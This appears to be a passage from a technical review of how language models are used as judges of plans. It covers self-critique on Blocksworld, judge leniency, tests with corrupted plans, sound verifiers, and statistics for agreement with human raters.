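Multimodal judges can also decide whether a task is possible before anyone writes a plan, and whether a robot succeeded at it. *ManiTaskGen* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses by comparing the majority vote of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) with the consensus of three people.

The feasibility test used 100 household tasks, such as arranging objects on a table to look like a staircase. The models judged whether a robot that can only move around, pick things up and put them down could do each task. Their majority vote matched people's judgments on 92 tasks. It accepted seven of the 39 tasks that people had marked as infeasible, a false positive rate of 18%, and rejected only one of the 61 feasible tasks.

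Requiring all three models to agree would have cut the false positive rate to 5% (2 of 39), but it would also have rejected 30 of the 61 feasible tasks. That trade-off may be acceptable for generating practice tasks, where rejecting an idea does little harm. The requirement would be much less useful for a household robot that has to respond to its owner's requests.

Judging results was harder. For each of 100 attempts, the models compared images from before and after, and their majority vote agreed with people on 85. Gemini alone agreed on 84, so voting added almost nothing. The majority wrongly passed five attempts and wrongly failed ten. Two people agreed on 94% of the attempts on average, so unclear tasks probably don't explain most of the models' mistakes.

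In a separate set of attempts, models estimated success rates only four or five points higher than people did. The gap was small because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancelled out, but models and people disagreed on 22.7% of attempts. Dai and colleagues rechecked those cases, attributed 47.1% of them to mistakes by the models and considered the rest ambiguous. In one clear mistake, the task was to move objects to the left side of a table. The objects ended up on the right, but the judge marked the attempt as successful.

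### Plans with a picture for each step

How-to guides often have a picture for every step, so a judge has to check whether the pictures match the text. *MMPlanner* (Tabassum, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for this. A model first describes the picture in up to 50 words, without being shown the step. It then reads the step and rates from 0 to 100 how well the picture shows the action and the state of the objects afterwards.

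Fourteen people rated 30 pairs of steps and pictures. The new score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with their ratings, compared with 0.37 for CLIPScore, an older measure of the general similarity between an image and text. The new score is probably better at detecting details such as whether butter has been mixed into flour. But with only 30 pairs, a rough 95% interval for the 0.57 runs from about 0.26 to 0.77, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

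Tabassum and colleagues also tested a judge that reads only the text of a plan. They deleted steps at random from recipes and had two models rate the remaining plan from 0 to 100.

| Steps deleted | GPT-3.5 | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| 20% | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| 50% | 78.1 | 70.1 |
| 80% | 75.0 | 50.6 |

Both models ranked the groups correctly, giving lower scores when more steps were missing, but their scores were badly calibrated. The prompt assigned 60 to plans that missed some important steps and 20 to plans that missed many, yet GPT-3.5 gave an average of 75 to recipes missing four fifths of their steps. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest human feedback, better prompts or preference-based fine-tuning as possible remedies.

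Text can also hide bad pictures. In another test, a model had to put five shuffled steps back in order. With text and pictures, it placed about 74% of the steps correctly for both MMPlanner and an older system, which made their pictures look equally good. With pictures alone, it placed 27.5% correctly for MMPlanner and 21.7% for the older system, compared with 20% for guessing.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance Multimodal Consistency and Coherence for Text-Image Plan Generation*, found a similar contrast when they scored text and pictures separately. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge plans for everyday tasks from the website wikiHow against reference plans. The text of GPT-4o's plans averaged 4.84 to 4.97 on four criteria, near the top of the scale, but the match between text and pictures averaged only 1.56. In one plan for growing onions in water, the text specified indirect sunlight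 but the picture showed direct sun, and a later picture showed the onions in soil.

Lu and colleagues' system raised the score for how well text and pictures match to 2.58, while none of the four text scores changed by more than 0.07.

### Testing perception and supplying facts

Testing a multimodal judge's visual perception separately, without a plan, helps show whether the judge is worth using. Questions such as "Is the drawer open?" or "Which path comes closer to a wall?" should cover the properties that the verdict depends on and have known answers. The test needs close cases as well as obvious ones, because GPT-4o's accuracy on clearance depended heavily on the size of the difference. "Yes" and "no" should be correct equally often, so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same answer.

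The next step is to have the judge score the same plans under four conditions and compare its accuracy.

| The judge receives | What the result can show |
| --- | --- |
| Plan and image | How well it does in normal use |
| Plan, image and correct facts as text | If accuracy rises sharply, it was failing to see those facts |
| Plan and facts | If accuracy is at least as high as with the image, the image can be left out |
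| Plan only | If accuracy is as high as with the image, the image isn't helping |

If accuracy stays low even when the judge is given the facts, it either fails to identify what matters or combines the facts incorrectly. Naming the relevant properties in the prompt helps distinguish these problems. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) applies a similar idea to visual questions in general, measuring how many of a model's errors better perception would fix and how many better reasoning would fix. The paper stresses that the main weakness can differ between models on the same task, so the test needs to be repeated for each new judge.

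In normal use, a program should calculate whatever it can from maps, sensors or a simulator, such as the truck's turns and clearances, and give the results to the judge as text. If the scenario makes clear how to weigh those measurements, the program can choose the path itself. The judge is more useful when the request is vague and someone has to work out which properties matter.

Some facts will still have to come from the image. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) has a useful prompt for this. The judge receives the photograph that the planner saw, the task, the list of allowed objects, the robot's skills and the plan. It summarises the visible scene, including anything hidden from view, and then reports contradictions, such as a step that opens a drawer that is already open. For each problem, it gives the step number and the evidence, so that someone can check the claim against the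 photograph. This check is wise given the invented turns in PathEval.

Measurements can be wrong too. Dai and colleagues randomly shifted the recorded positions of objects and had their system generate tasks from the altered data. Without any shift, 90% of two-step tasks were valid. This fell to 79% with errors of up to 5 cm in each horizontal direction, and to 53% with errors of up to 25 cm. Such errors would also affect a judge that relies on measurements, so the prompt should include the likely size of the error. A plan that leaves less room than the likely error should go to a person or wait for a new measurement.

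## Why weak plans receive high scores and how to test for it

A judge model can approve a plan that can't work even when the prompt contains every fact needed to reject it. The best-known early example comes from block stacking, where a program can determine for certain whether a plan is valid.

### GPT-4 and the block-stacking plans

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, 2023) had GPT-4 both write and check plans for 100 problems in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about moving blocks from one arrangement to another. When GPT-4 rejected a plan, it explained why and tried again with that explanation in the prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. VAL, a sound verifier for plans written in PDDL, then checked the last plan for each problem.

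| | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid according to VAL | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid according to VAL | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

GPT-4 was right about 61 of the 100 plans, little better than chance. Since 55% of the plans were valid and GPT-4 accepted 92%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.55 × 0.92 + 0.45 × 0.08 = 0.542. Kappa is therefore (0.61 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542), or about 0.15. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false positive rate of 84%.

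The 84% false positive rate covers only the last plan for each problem, and the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. GPT-4 checked 3.48 plans per problem on average, so it must have rejected about 250 earlier plans that the table leaves out. If all of those were invalid, its false positive rate across every plan it checked was about 13%.

Even a 13% error rate is a serious problem when the planner keeps trying until the judge accepts a plan. If the planner makes 15 attempts at a problem it can't solve, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has an 88% chance of accepting at least one failed plan.

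### Self-critique against a sound verifier

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems in one attempt, 55 when it judged its own plans, and 88 when VAL judged them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to other puzzles, including Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names of actions and conditions disguised.

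| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, says only that the plan is wrong | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, names the first error | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, 15 attempts with no feedback | 68% | 9% |

Self-critique also lowered GPT-4's success on two puzzles that don't involve plans. Stechly and colleagues conclude that a loop helps mostly because it provides many attempts and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The Blocksworld results don't fully support this, since feedback that named the first error raised success from 60% to 87%.

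They also tested GPT-4's verdicts outside the loop, on 500 plans for Blocksworld and 500 for Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, it passed 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). Those counts imply an accuracy of 82%, although the paper reports 72%. In Mystery Blocksworld, it passed only 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. Its accuracy was 80%, but its kappa was only about 0.04. The same model can therefore be lenient in one setting and far too strict in another, so it needs testing on the kind of plan it will judge.

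### The judge loses track of the world

To check a plan properly, a judge must work out what each action changes and whether the next action is still possible. Many judges don't do this unless the prompt requires it. In the Google DeepMind study *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro look up each action's preconditions, check that they held, apply the action and write out the resulting state. They then removed parts of the prompt and repeated the experiment on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. In every version, about 56% of the first plans were valid.

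| Instructions to the judge | Valid plans after ten rounds of critique |
| --- | --- |
| Rules of the puzzle and the three-part check | 79.5% |
| Three-part check without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only told to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only told to reason about the plan | 57.5% |

With the last prompt, self-critique achieved almost nothing, apparently because the judge approved most plans at or near the first attempt, although over 40% of the first plans were wrong. The evidence is that this version used only about 3,400 model calls for 1,000 problems, when even accepting every first plan would have taken 2,000. With the better prompts, false positives were still the most common error, but taking the majority of five verdicts raised the final result to 84.6%.

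Some tasks make the state harder to track than others. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag of coloured balls, where each action either adds balls of one colour or removes all balls of one colour. If red balls can be added only when the bag has none, additions and removals of red must alternate, so counting them shows whether the bag contains any. If red balls can be added at any time, the counts aren't enough. After three additions and one removal, the bag has no red balls only if the removal came last.

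Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to check long plans from short examples in tasks of the first kind. They also show that their theory does not predict this ability for some tasks of the second kind. The proofs concern models trained to check plans, but they suggest why writing out each state helps a prompted judge. The judge can then read the latest state instead of working it out from every earlier action.

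Reasoning models have largely solved the problem for short plans with explicit rules. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-5 and GPT-4o could tell if plans from a simplified version of PlanBench, a public planning benchmark, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o passed about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones. GPT-5 made each kind of mistake less than 1% of the time, even on a low reasoning setting.

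Household plans are harder to check because nobody has written down all the rules. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could find unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps in 100 recorded household tasks. In one pass, o4-mini found 80% of the errors and DeepSeek-R1 found 68%, though DeepSeek-R1 never flagged a step that was fine. The models tended to miss inefficiencies involving steps that were far apart, such as picking up an object long before using it.

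Newer models still have trouble tracking how the state changes during physical tasks. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 out of 100 on open-ended questions about these changes, compared with 34.0 for GPT-4o. The models answered questions about plans but weren't asked to judge them, and another model graded the answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-5's near-perfect PlanBench score would carry over to physical tasks such as cooking.

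A larger model may help detect some flaws more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved action checking and plan validation, but did little to help models identify which states are reachable or which conditions every valid plan must meet along the way. A judge without a reference may need to identify those conditions to notice a missing step. The models' verdicts on candidate answers were also less accurate (0.50) than those of a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity (0.66), so that activity evidently contained useful information that the models' verdicts didn't reflect.

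### The judge rewards text that looks good

In Planorama, the models' preferences depended partly on plan length and repeated words, which had little to do with how much a plan helped. An incomplete plan can also look complete. In MMPlanner's missing-step test, GPT-3.5 gave high scores to recipes with most of their steps deleted.

The most detailed examples come from judging code. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a tidy program with well-chosen names that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a program that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but treated a serious flaw as a strength, so telling it to read more carefully probably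 wouldn't have helped.

Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions four times, partly to reduce leniency, and exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. This is weak evidence for any particular wording, because the test had 54 codebases and the last improvement was a net gain of only five. A model also produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54. Still, putting the reasons first takes little effort to try.

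### The judge gives credit for a mention

A judge may decide that a plan deals with something in the rubric just because the plan mentions it. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) includes a borderline case from a plan to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One rubric question was whether the plan would analyse how task difficulty affects the harm that jailbreaks do to a model's performance. The plan only suggested, as an option, comparing two answer styles to see whether multi-step reasoning suffered more. The judge correctly answered no, but a more lenient one could easily have accepted this.

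*Idea2Plan* tests whether models can turn a research idea into a plan. To check the judges, two people answered every yes/no rubric question for 30 plans, each for an idea from a different paper, and a third person settled disagreements. The first two people agreed on 88.4% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.77. Precision and recall in the table refer to the judge's yes answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per plan |
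| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | $0.17 |

Every judge made more false positives than false negatives. Even for GPT-5, which had the best F1, about 8% of yes answers were wrong, and for GPT-5-mini about 26% were. The study doesn't break these errors down by cause, so some may be unrelated to mentions. People make the same mistake. In the study by Goel and colleagues, annotators accepted criteria that a plan addressed only imperfectly.

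Longer plans are more likely to mention the items on a rubric. When the researchers allowed longer answers, plans by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini got higher scores. Those plans may have been more complete, or they may only have listed more topics, and we can't tell which from the rubric scores.

One remedy is to write questions that a plan can't satisfy just by mentioning a topic. For example, "Does the plan consider the budget?" could become "Do the listed prices add up to $15 or less?" Another is to have the judge look for critical failures, as *How2Everything* (2026) does for how-to instructions. These are problems that prevent the goal from being reached or make the instructions unusable. A judge looking for such failures is less likely to reward a plan for covering many topics.

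### The judge shares the planner's blind spots

A model that wrongly treats an action as possible may include it in a plan and then approve it when judging that plan. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the other causes. Valmeekam and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles, so we can't tell from their results whether another model of similar ability would have caught more of GPT-4's mistakes.

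A model can still judge plans well when the same model wrote them. Bohnet and colleagues report that on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced valid plans 85.5% of the time with its own critiques and 91.5% with perfect feedback. A detailed checking procedure evidently prevented most of the harm from using one model for both roles.

Using several different judges can help if they miss different errors. In *C2-Faith* (2026), all three judges caught the same 79.8% of the faulty steps that researchers had planted in mathematical reasoning, and at least one judge missed each of the others. To test whether judges overlook the kinds of errors their own models make when planning, developers can collect plans that failed in practice from several planners, then check whether each judge passes failed plans from its own model more often than other judges do.

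### The metric passes what it can't assess

Some high scores are defaults, given when the evaluator finds no plan to judge. DeepEval's *Plan Quality* metric, part of a software library for testing AI applications, looks for a plan in the log of an agent's run and scores how well it suits the task. According to the documentation, a run gets a score of 1, the maximum, if the metric finds no plan, and unexpected perfect scores usually mean the agent's planning is missing from the log.

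Counting a run with no visible plan as a perfect plan distorts the average, although an agent that didn't need a plan arguably shouldn't be penalised. Suppose 40 of 100 runs have no visible plan and the other 60 have plans that average 0.6. The reported average is 0.76, and it would rise further if the agent stopped writing down its worst plans. When the judge built by Oota and colleagues can't find a plan, it reports that instead of treating the plan as perfect. Developers who use the DeepEval metric can get a similar result by excluding runs with no visible plan from the average and reporting how many there were.

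Error handling can have the same effect. In one of Wahi's tests, an automated optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

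### Testing the judge with corrupted plans

The simplest test for leniency starts by taking plans known to be good and damaging each one in a specific way. Suppose the goal is to bake a cake with ingredients that cost no more than $15, in a kitchen that has an oven and a whisk but no electric mixer. A good plan is to buy the ingredients for $12, heat the oven, whisk the ingredients into a batter, pour it into a tin and bake it.

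| Damage | Corrupted version of the cake plan |
| --- | --- |
| Delete a necessary step | The plan ends with the batter in the tin |
| Swap two dependent steps | Pouring the batter comes before making it |
| Break the budget | The ingredients cost $18 |
| Add an impossible action | An extra step uses an electric mixer |

Each copy should contain only one kind of damage, so that a change in the score has a clear cause. The remaining steps need renumbering after a deletion, as in the prompt for generating faulty plans in *APTBench* (2025), because a jump from step 3 to step 5 would reveal the deletion. *StepBench* (2026) suggests another kind of damage, replacing a step with one from a different procedure in the same category, so that the wrong step still looks plausible.

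A person or a verifier should confirm that each change breaks the plan. Heating the oven and whisking the ingredients can happen in either order, so a judge is right to pass a plan that swaps them. Deleting a random step can also leave a working plan, because some steps are optional.

The test also needs changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as new formatting or a paraphrase. Without them, a judge that lowers its score after any edit would seem to be good at finding errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, combines these changes with ones that should alter the verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds repeated sentences to a text, which makes it longer and worse, so a higher score means the judge is rewarding length.

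The judge should score every version in a separate conversation, without knowing which is the original. The average fall for one kind of damage is

fall = (1/n) Σ(J(gᵢ) − J(bᵢ))

where J(gᵢ) is the score for good plan i, J(bᵢ) is the score for its damaged copy, and n is the number of pairs. The following invented results are for 50 plans scored from 1 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.

| Version | Average score | Fall | Plans passed |
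| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.6 | – | 47 of 50 |
| Paraphrased | 4.5 | 0.1 | 46 of 50 |
| Necessary step deleted | 3.9 | 0.7 | 34 of 50 |
| Dependent steps swapped | 4.4 | 0.2 | 43 of 50 |
| Budget broken | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5 of 50 |
| Impossible action added | 3.4 | 1.2 | 22 of 50 |

This judge usually detects a broken budget but barely lowers its score when steps are in the wrong order, where its false positive rate is 86%. The average fall in score across all four kinds of damage is 1.1, which would hide this problem. Both the fall and the pass rate are worth recording, because a judge can lower its score for nearly every damaged plan and still leave most above the pass mark. A higher pass mark may be enough in that case, but no pass mark will help if the scores barely change.

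Fifty plans are enough to find a large weakness but not to show that a judge is safe. A judge that passes none of the 50 damaged plans could still have a false positive rate as high as about 6%. Developers can also use the measured error rates to correct an overall pass rate if the test plans resemble those the judge will evaluate in use.

A few extra cases cover the other causes of leniency:

- an $18 shopping list followed by "Keep the total below $15", to see whether the judge gives credit for a mention
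- an empty plan and an unreadable judge response, to see what the software does by default
- real plans that failed, because planted errors may be unlike the ones a planner makes

### When to add a rule check or a sound verifier

A program should check any requirement that it can check exactly. *Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) lists typical checks for workflows: every required task appears exactly once, steps come after the steps they depend on, each task uses an allowed tool, and the plan respects capacity limits and time windows. In the cake example, if the plan lists prices and tools in a fixed format, a program could add up the prices and check that the kitchen has every tool.

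The program's rejection should be final, so that good marks for clarity can't outweigh a broken budget. Wahi applies this rule to proposed prompt changes. A model can reject a change that passed the mechanical checks but can't approve one that failed them. For plans, the judge would assess only what the program doesn't check, such as whether an itinerary suits a family with small children.

The rules need testing too. *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, uses no model judges because they can't certify that a plan is executable. It confirms that the reference plan for every task gets full marks for correctness, which shows that the rules don't reject a known good plan. The corrupted plans test whether the rules catch bad plans, since each one should fail the rule it was designed to break.

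A full, sound verifier such as VAL is worth adding when the actions have exact preconditions and effects and a false positive would have serious consequences. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tests some of the strongest models of its time and still counts a problem as solved only if VAL accepts the plan. A verifier matters more when a planner can retry until a plan passes, because even a small false positive rate adds up over many attempts.

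The guarantee covers only what the verifier receives. If a model has to translate an ordinary-language plan into a formal one, the translation can be wrong. Ramani and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model, which a program then checked. About 7% of the cases produced no usable verdict, and accuracy on the rest was 95.9%, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. Some translations passed the check without fully capturing the original plan. It is safer to have the planner write its actions in a fixed format from the start and to have a person check the formal rules once, before any plan depends on them.

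## Measuring agreement with human raters

Researchers can use corrupted plans and sound verifiers to test a judge on questions with known answers. Many questions about plans, such as whether a plan is detailed enough or suits a particular traveller, have no known answer, so researchers usually compare the judge's ratings with people's. The measured agreement depends on the judge, but also on which plans are sampled and how well people agree with each other.

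### Thirty pairs of robot plans

*Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly* (Park, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) introduces SelfReVision, a method for improving robot plans. A small multimodal model writes a plan for the scene in a photograph, criticises it, revises it and checks whether the revision is better. When GPT-4o compared the first and revised plans for photographs of real places, it picked the revised plan 77% of the time and the first plan 8% of the time.

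To check this judge, the researchers took 30 pairs, each with a first plan and a revised one. Three people saw the plans under random labels and chose plan A, plan B or a tie on five criteria. GPT-4o judged the same pairs three times at a temperature of 0.6, which allows its answers to vary. Park and colleagues measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which in its basic form is

B = (A − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

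where A is raw agreement and q is the number of possible answers, in this case three. It resembles kappa but assumes that someone guessing would choose each answer equally often.

| Criterion | Two people | Two GPT-4o runs | A person and GPT-4o | All three people agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the request | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 60% |
| Order of steps | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 43% |
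| Completeness | 0.425 | 0.850 | 0.558 | 40% |
| Fit with the photograph | 0.575 | 0.800 | 0.567 | 50% |
| Overall quality | 0.250 | 0.950 | 0.442 | 27% |

Averaged over the five criteria, agreement was 0.52 between a person and GPT-4o and 0.50 between two people. Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is "meaningfully aligned with human judgment".

The results for single criteria support a weaker conclusion. On coverage, people agreed with each other fairly well, and GPT-4o agreed with them less. On overall quality, GPT-4o agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it a better rater than a person, because people agreed so little that there wasn't much consensus to match.

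A judge can also get this result by always giving the most popular answer. Suppose each person independently picks the revised plan at random 70% of the time and the first plan otherwise. Two people then agree on 58% of pairs, for a coefficient of 0.37. A judge that always picks the revised plan agrees with each person 70% of the time, for a coefficient of 0.55, although its kappa is 0. GPT-4o strongly favoured revised plans overall and gave nearly the same answers every time. A table of how often people and GPT-4o chose each answer would show how much of their agreement came from GPT-4o favouring the popular answer.

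The sample is also small. All three people agreed on overall quality for only 8 of the 30 pairs (27%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 44%). For one person and one judge, a basic coefficient of 0.44 on 30 pairs would have an interval of about ±0.26. Averaging over three people narrows this somewhat, but the difference between 0.44 and 0.25 could still be due to chance.

Two details make the coefficients harder to interpret. If all three people agreed on coverage for 60% of pairs, the basic formula can't give more than 0.60, so the published 0.750 probably comes from a weighted version that gives partial credit when one rater calls a tie. People also compared two plans side by side, while the published prompt has GPT-4o score one plan at a time from 1 to 5. Some of the disagreement between people and GPT-4o may come from this difference in format.

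Carrying out the plans gives better evidence that the revisions helped. In a simulation with six blocks, plans by the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open-weight model, succeeded 16% of the time before revision and 45% afterwards, as judged by a person who looked at the final arrangements. This supports GPT-4o's general preference for revised plans, but doesn't show that its choice was correct for any particular pair.

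### Why repeated runs are not extra raters

The coefficient of 0.95 between runs of GPT-4o shows only that the model gives nearly the same answers each time. Three such runs provide little more information than one, so the nine pairings of a person with a run provide little more than three pairings would.

Tiwari's study of short answers, described earlier, shows that a judge can be very consistent and still agree poorly with people. Both small judges nearly always repeated their own scores, but their Pearson correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen, but its scores were further from the human ones, with an average error of 27.7 points out of 100 compared with Qwen's 18.6.

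The average pairwise correlation among the nine annotators was 0.967, so noise in their ratings can't explain the judges' poor results. Length doesn't explain them either, since adjusting for it changed each correlation by less than 0.03.

The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people. Agreement between different models is therefore also weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same mistakes.

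The overall correlations hid a large difference between the judges on maths questions, where LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was 0.026 and Qwen's was 0.506. Each category had only 60 answers, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a reason to report results for plans by type of task as well as by criterion.

It still makes sense to repeat a few judgments, because a judge whose ratings change from run to run can't be reliable. After that check, rating more plans is more useful than repeating more judgments.

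### Choosing a fair human baseline

*Judge's Verdict*, the question-answering study mentioned earlier, had three trained annotators score each of 1,994 answers as its human baseline. The annotators first had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot. This training may be one reason their average kappa was as high as 0.80.

Of the 54 models the study tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also had a kappa within or above the human range. The other nine ranked the answers much as people did but matched the actual human scores less well.

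The researchers calculated each judge's kappa with one annotator at a time and then averaged the results. Many studies instead compare the judge with the majority vote, which gives it an unfair advantage if the baseline is agreement between individual people. Suppose three people and a judge each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time. The majority is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it 74% of the time and seems better than a person, although it is equally accurate.

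Majority votes are still useful as labels. To use them fairly, researchers can leave out one rater at a time, then compare both that rater and the judge with the majority vote of the others.

The human range also has to be measured well. *Judge's Verdict* defines it as one standard deviation either side of the average human kappa, but its three annotators form only three pairs. A standard deviation based on three values is very rough, even when each comes from nearly 2,000 answers.

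### When most plans score 4 or 5

AdaPlanBench, the household-planning test by Liu and colleagues, had a larger human check than SelfReVision. Eight people with PhD-level training each rated the final plans from 30 runs, 240 in total. They used the same eight criteria and definitions as the three model judges, whose scores the researchers averaged.

Exact matches were least common for physical plausibility and effectiveness. Across all criteria, more than 80% of the human scores were within one point of the judges' average. Liu and colleagues see this as close alignment, but a judge can reach that rate without reading the plans if most human scores are high.

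Suppose human raters score 100 plans, giving 75 plans a 5, 20 plans a 4, and 5 plans a 3. A judge that always gives a 5 matches the raters exactly 75% of the time and is within one point 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

The scores in AdaPlanBench were probably bunched in a similar way on some criteria. Across the ten planners, the judges' average was 4.69 out of 5 for the feasibility of the tools and 4.56 for safety, so most scores must have been near the top. The averages for physical plausibility and effectiveness were lower, at 4.08 and 3.72, which left more room to disagree. The weaker agreement on these two criteria may therefore come partly from the spread of scores and not only from worse judgment.

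These criteria are also likely to be harder to judge. One of GPT-5's plans for juicing an orange was to freeze the segments, rest them on two chopsticks over a glass and let them thaw. A judge has to know that most of the juice would stay in the pulp. The model judges gave this plan an average of 2 for physical plausibility, but they could easily miss a less obvious mistake of the same kind.

A one-point difference can also change the outcome, because the pass mark in AdaPlanBench is 4. If a person gives a plan 3 for effectiveness and the judges give it 4, the scores are "within one point" but the verdicts are opposite. Agreement on whether plans pass or fail would be more informative.

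Only one person rated each run, so there is no human baseline to show whether 60% exact agreement is good or bad for these criteria. Each person rated ten planners on three tasks, so the 240 runs cover at most 24 tasks. A strict annotator could make the judges look lenient on all 30 runs that annotator rated, and those results would not be independent.

Liu and colleagues also report that the three judges differed little, with an average standard deviation below 0.30 on every criterion. But they calculated the standard deviation from each judge's average score for each planner, and two judges can give a planner the same average while disagreeing about many of its individual plans.

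### Why agreement was high for personalised itineraries

*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Three people and GPT-4o rated 100 travel plans from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted a user's profile and request. The average weighted kappa between the people and the model was 0.815.

Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With linear weights, as in this study, it is

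κ_w = 1 − (average distance between the two scores) / (average distance expected by chance)

The expected distance depends on how widely the scores are spread, so the same judge can get very different results on different samples. In the invented example below, the judge matches a person's score 70% of the time and is otherwise one point off.

| | Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 | Half the scores are 4 and half are 5 |
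| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distance expected by chance | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.40 |

Nimasha and colleagues varied how personalised their plans were, which probably produced a wide spread of scores. Telling a generic itinerary from one built around a traveller's interests is also easier than choosing the better of two good ones.

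The criterion was narrow too. In the prompt's example, the traveller paints, visits galleries and cooks Italian food. A judge can compare these interests with the museums and restaurants in the itinerary without predicting what would happen on the trip. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore dates, budget and transport. The example itinerary gets a 5 for personalisation even though it is dated a year later than the requested trip.

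High agreement on this criterion is therefore not evidence about whether GPT-4o can tell if an itinerary would work, but it does support the researchers' later comparison. GPT-4o gave plans based on the request alone an average personalisation score of 40%, and gave plans that also used the traveller's profile 87%. This difference is large, and it is on the same criterion that people had checked. A difference of two or three points between well-personalised itineraries would need a separate check on such itineraries.

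The study doesn't report the agreement between its three human raters or a confidence interval for the 0.815. Without the human agreement figure, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was as good as a human rater or whether the task was so easy that people would have agreed with each other even more.

### Experts and model judges on research plans

Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans by having a copy of the original model grade its plans against rubrics taken from published papers. To test the trained model, they had 25 machine learning experts compare its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

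The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments, with a margin of 5.3 points. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2. These counts are close to the roughly 34 and 3 expected by chance if each expert had a 70% probability of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal. The result therefore shows a general preference for the trained model, but it doesn't show much agreement about the goals on which its plan was better.

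Goel and colleagues then compared the experts' majority choices with the choices of three model judges. If the experts voted independently in this way, a judge that always picked the trained model would match about 78% of the majority choices. None of the three model judges reached that figure on the overall comparison, so kappa is more informative here.

| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model | GPT-5 agreement (κ) | Gemini 2.5 Pro agreement (κ) | Claude Sonnet 4 agreement (κ) |
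| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 70.0% | 75.3% (0.44) | 73.9% (0.27) | 50.0% (0.08) |
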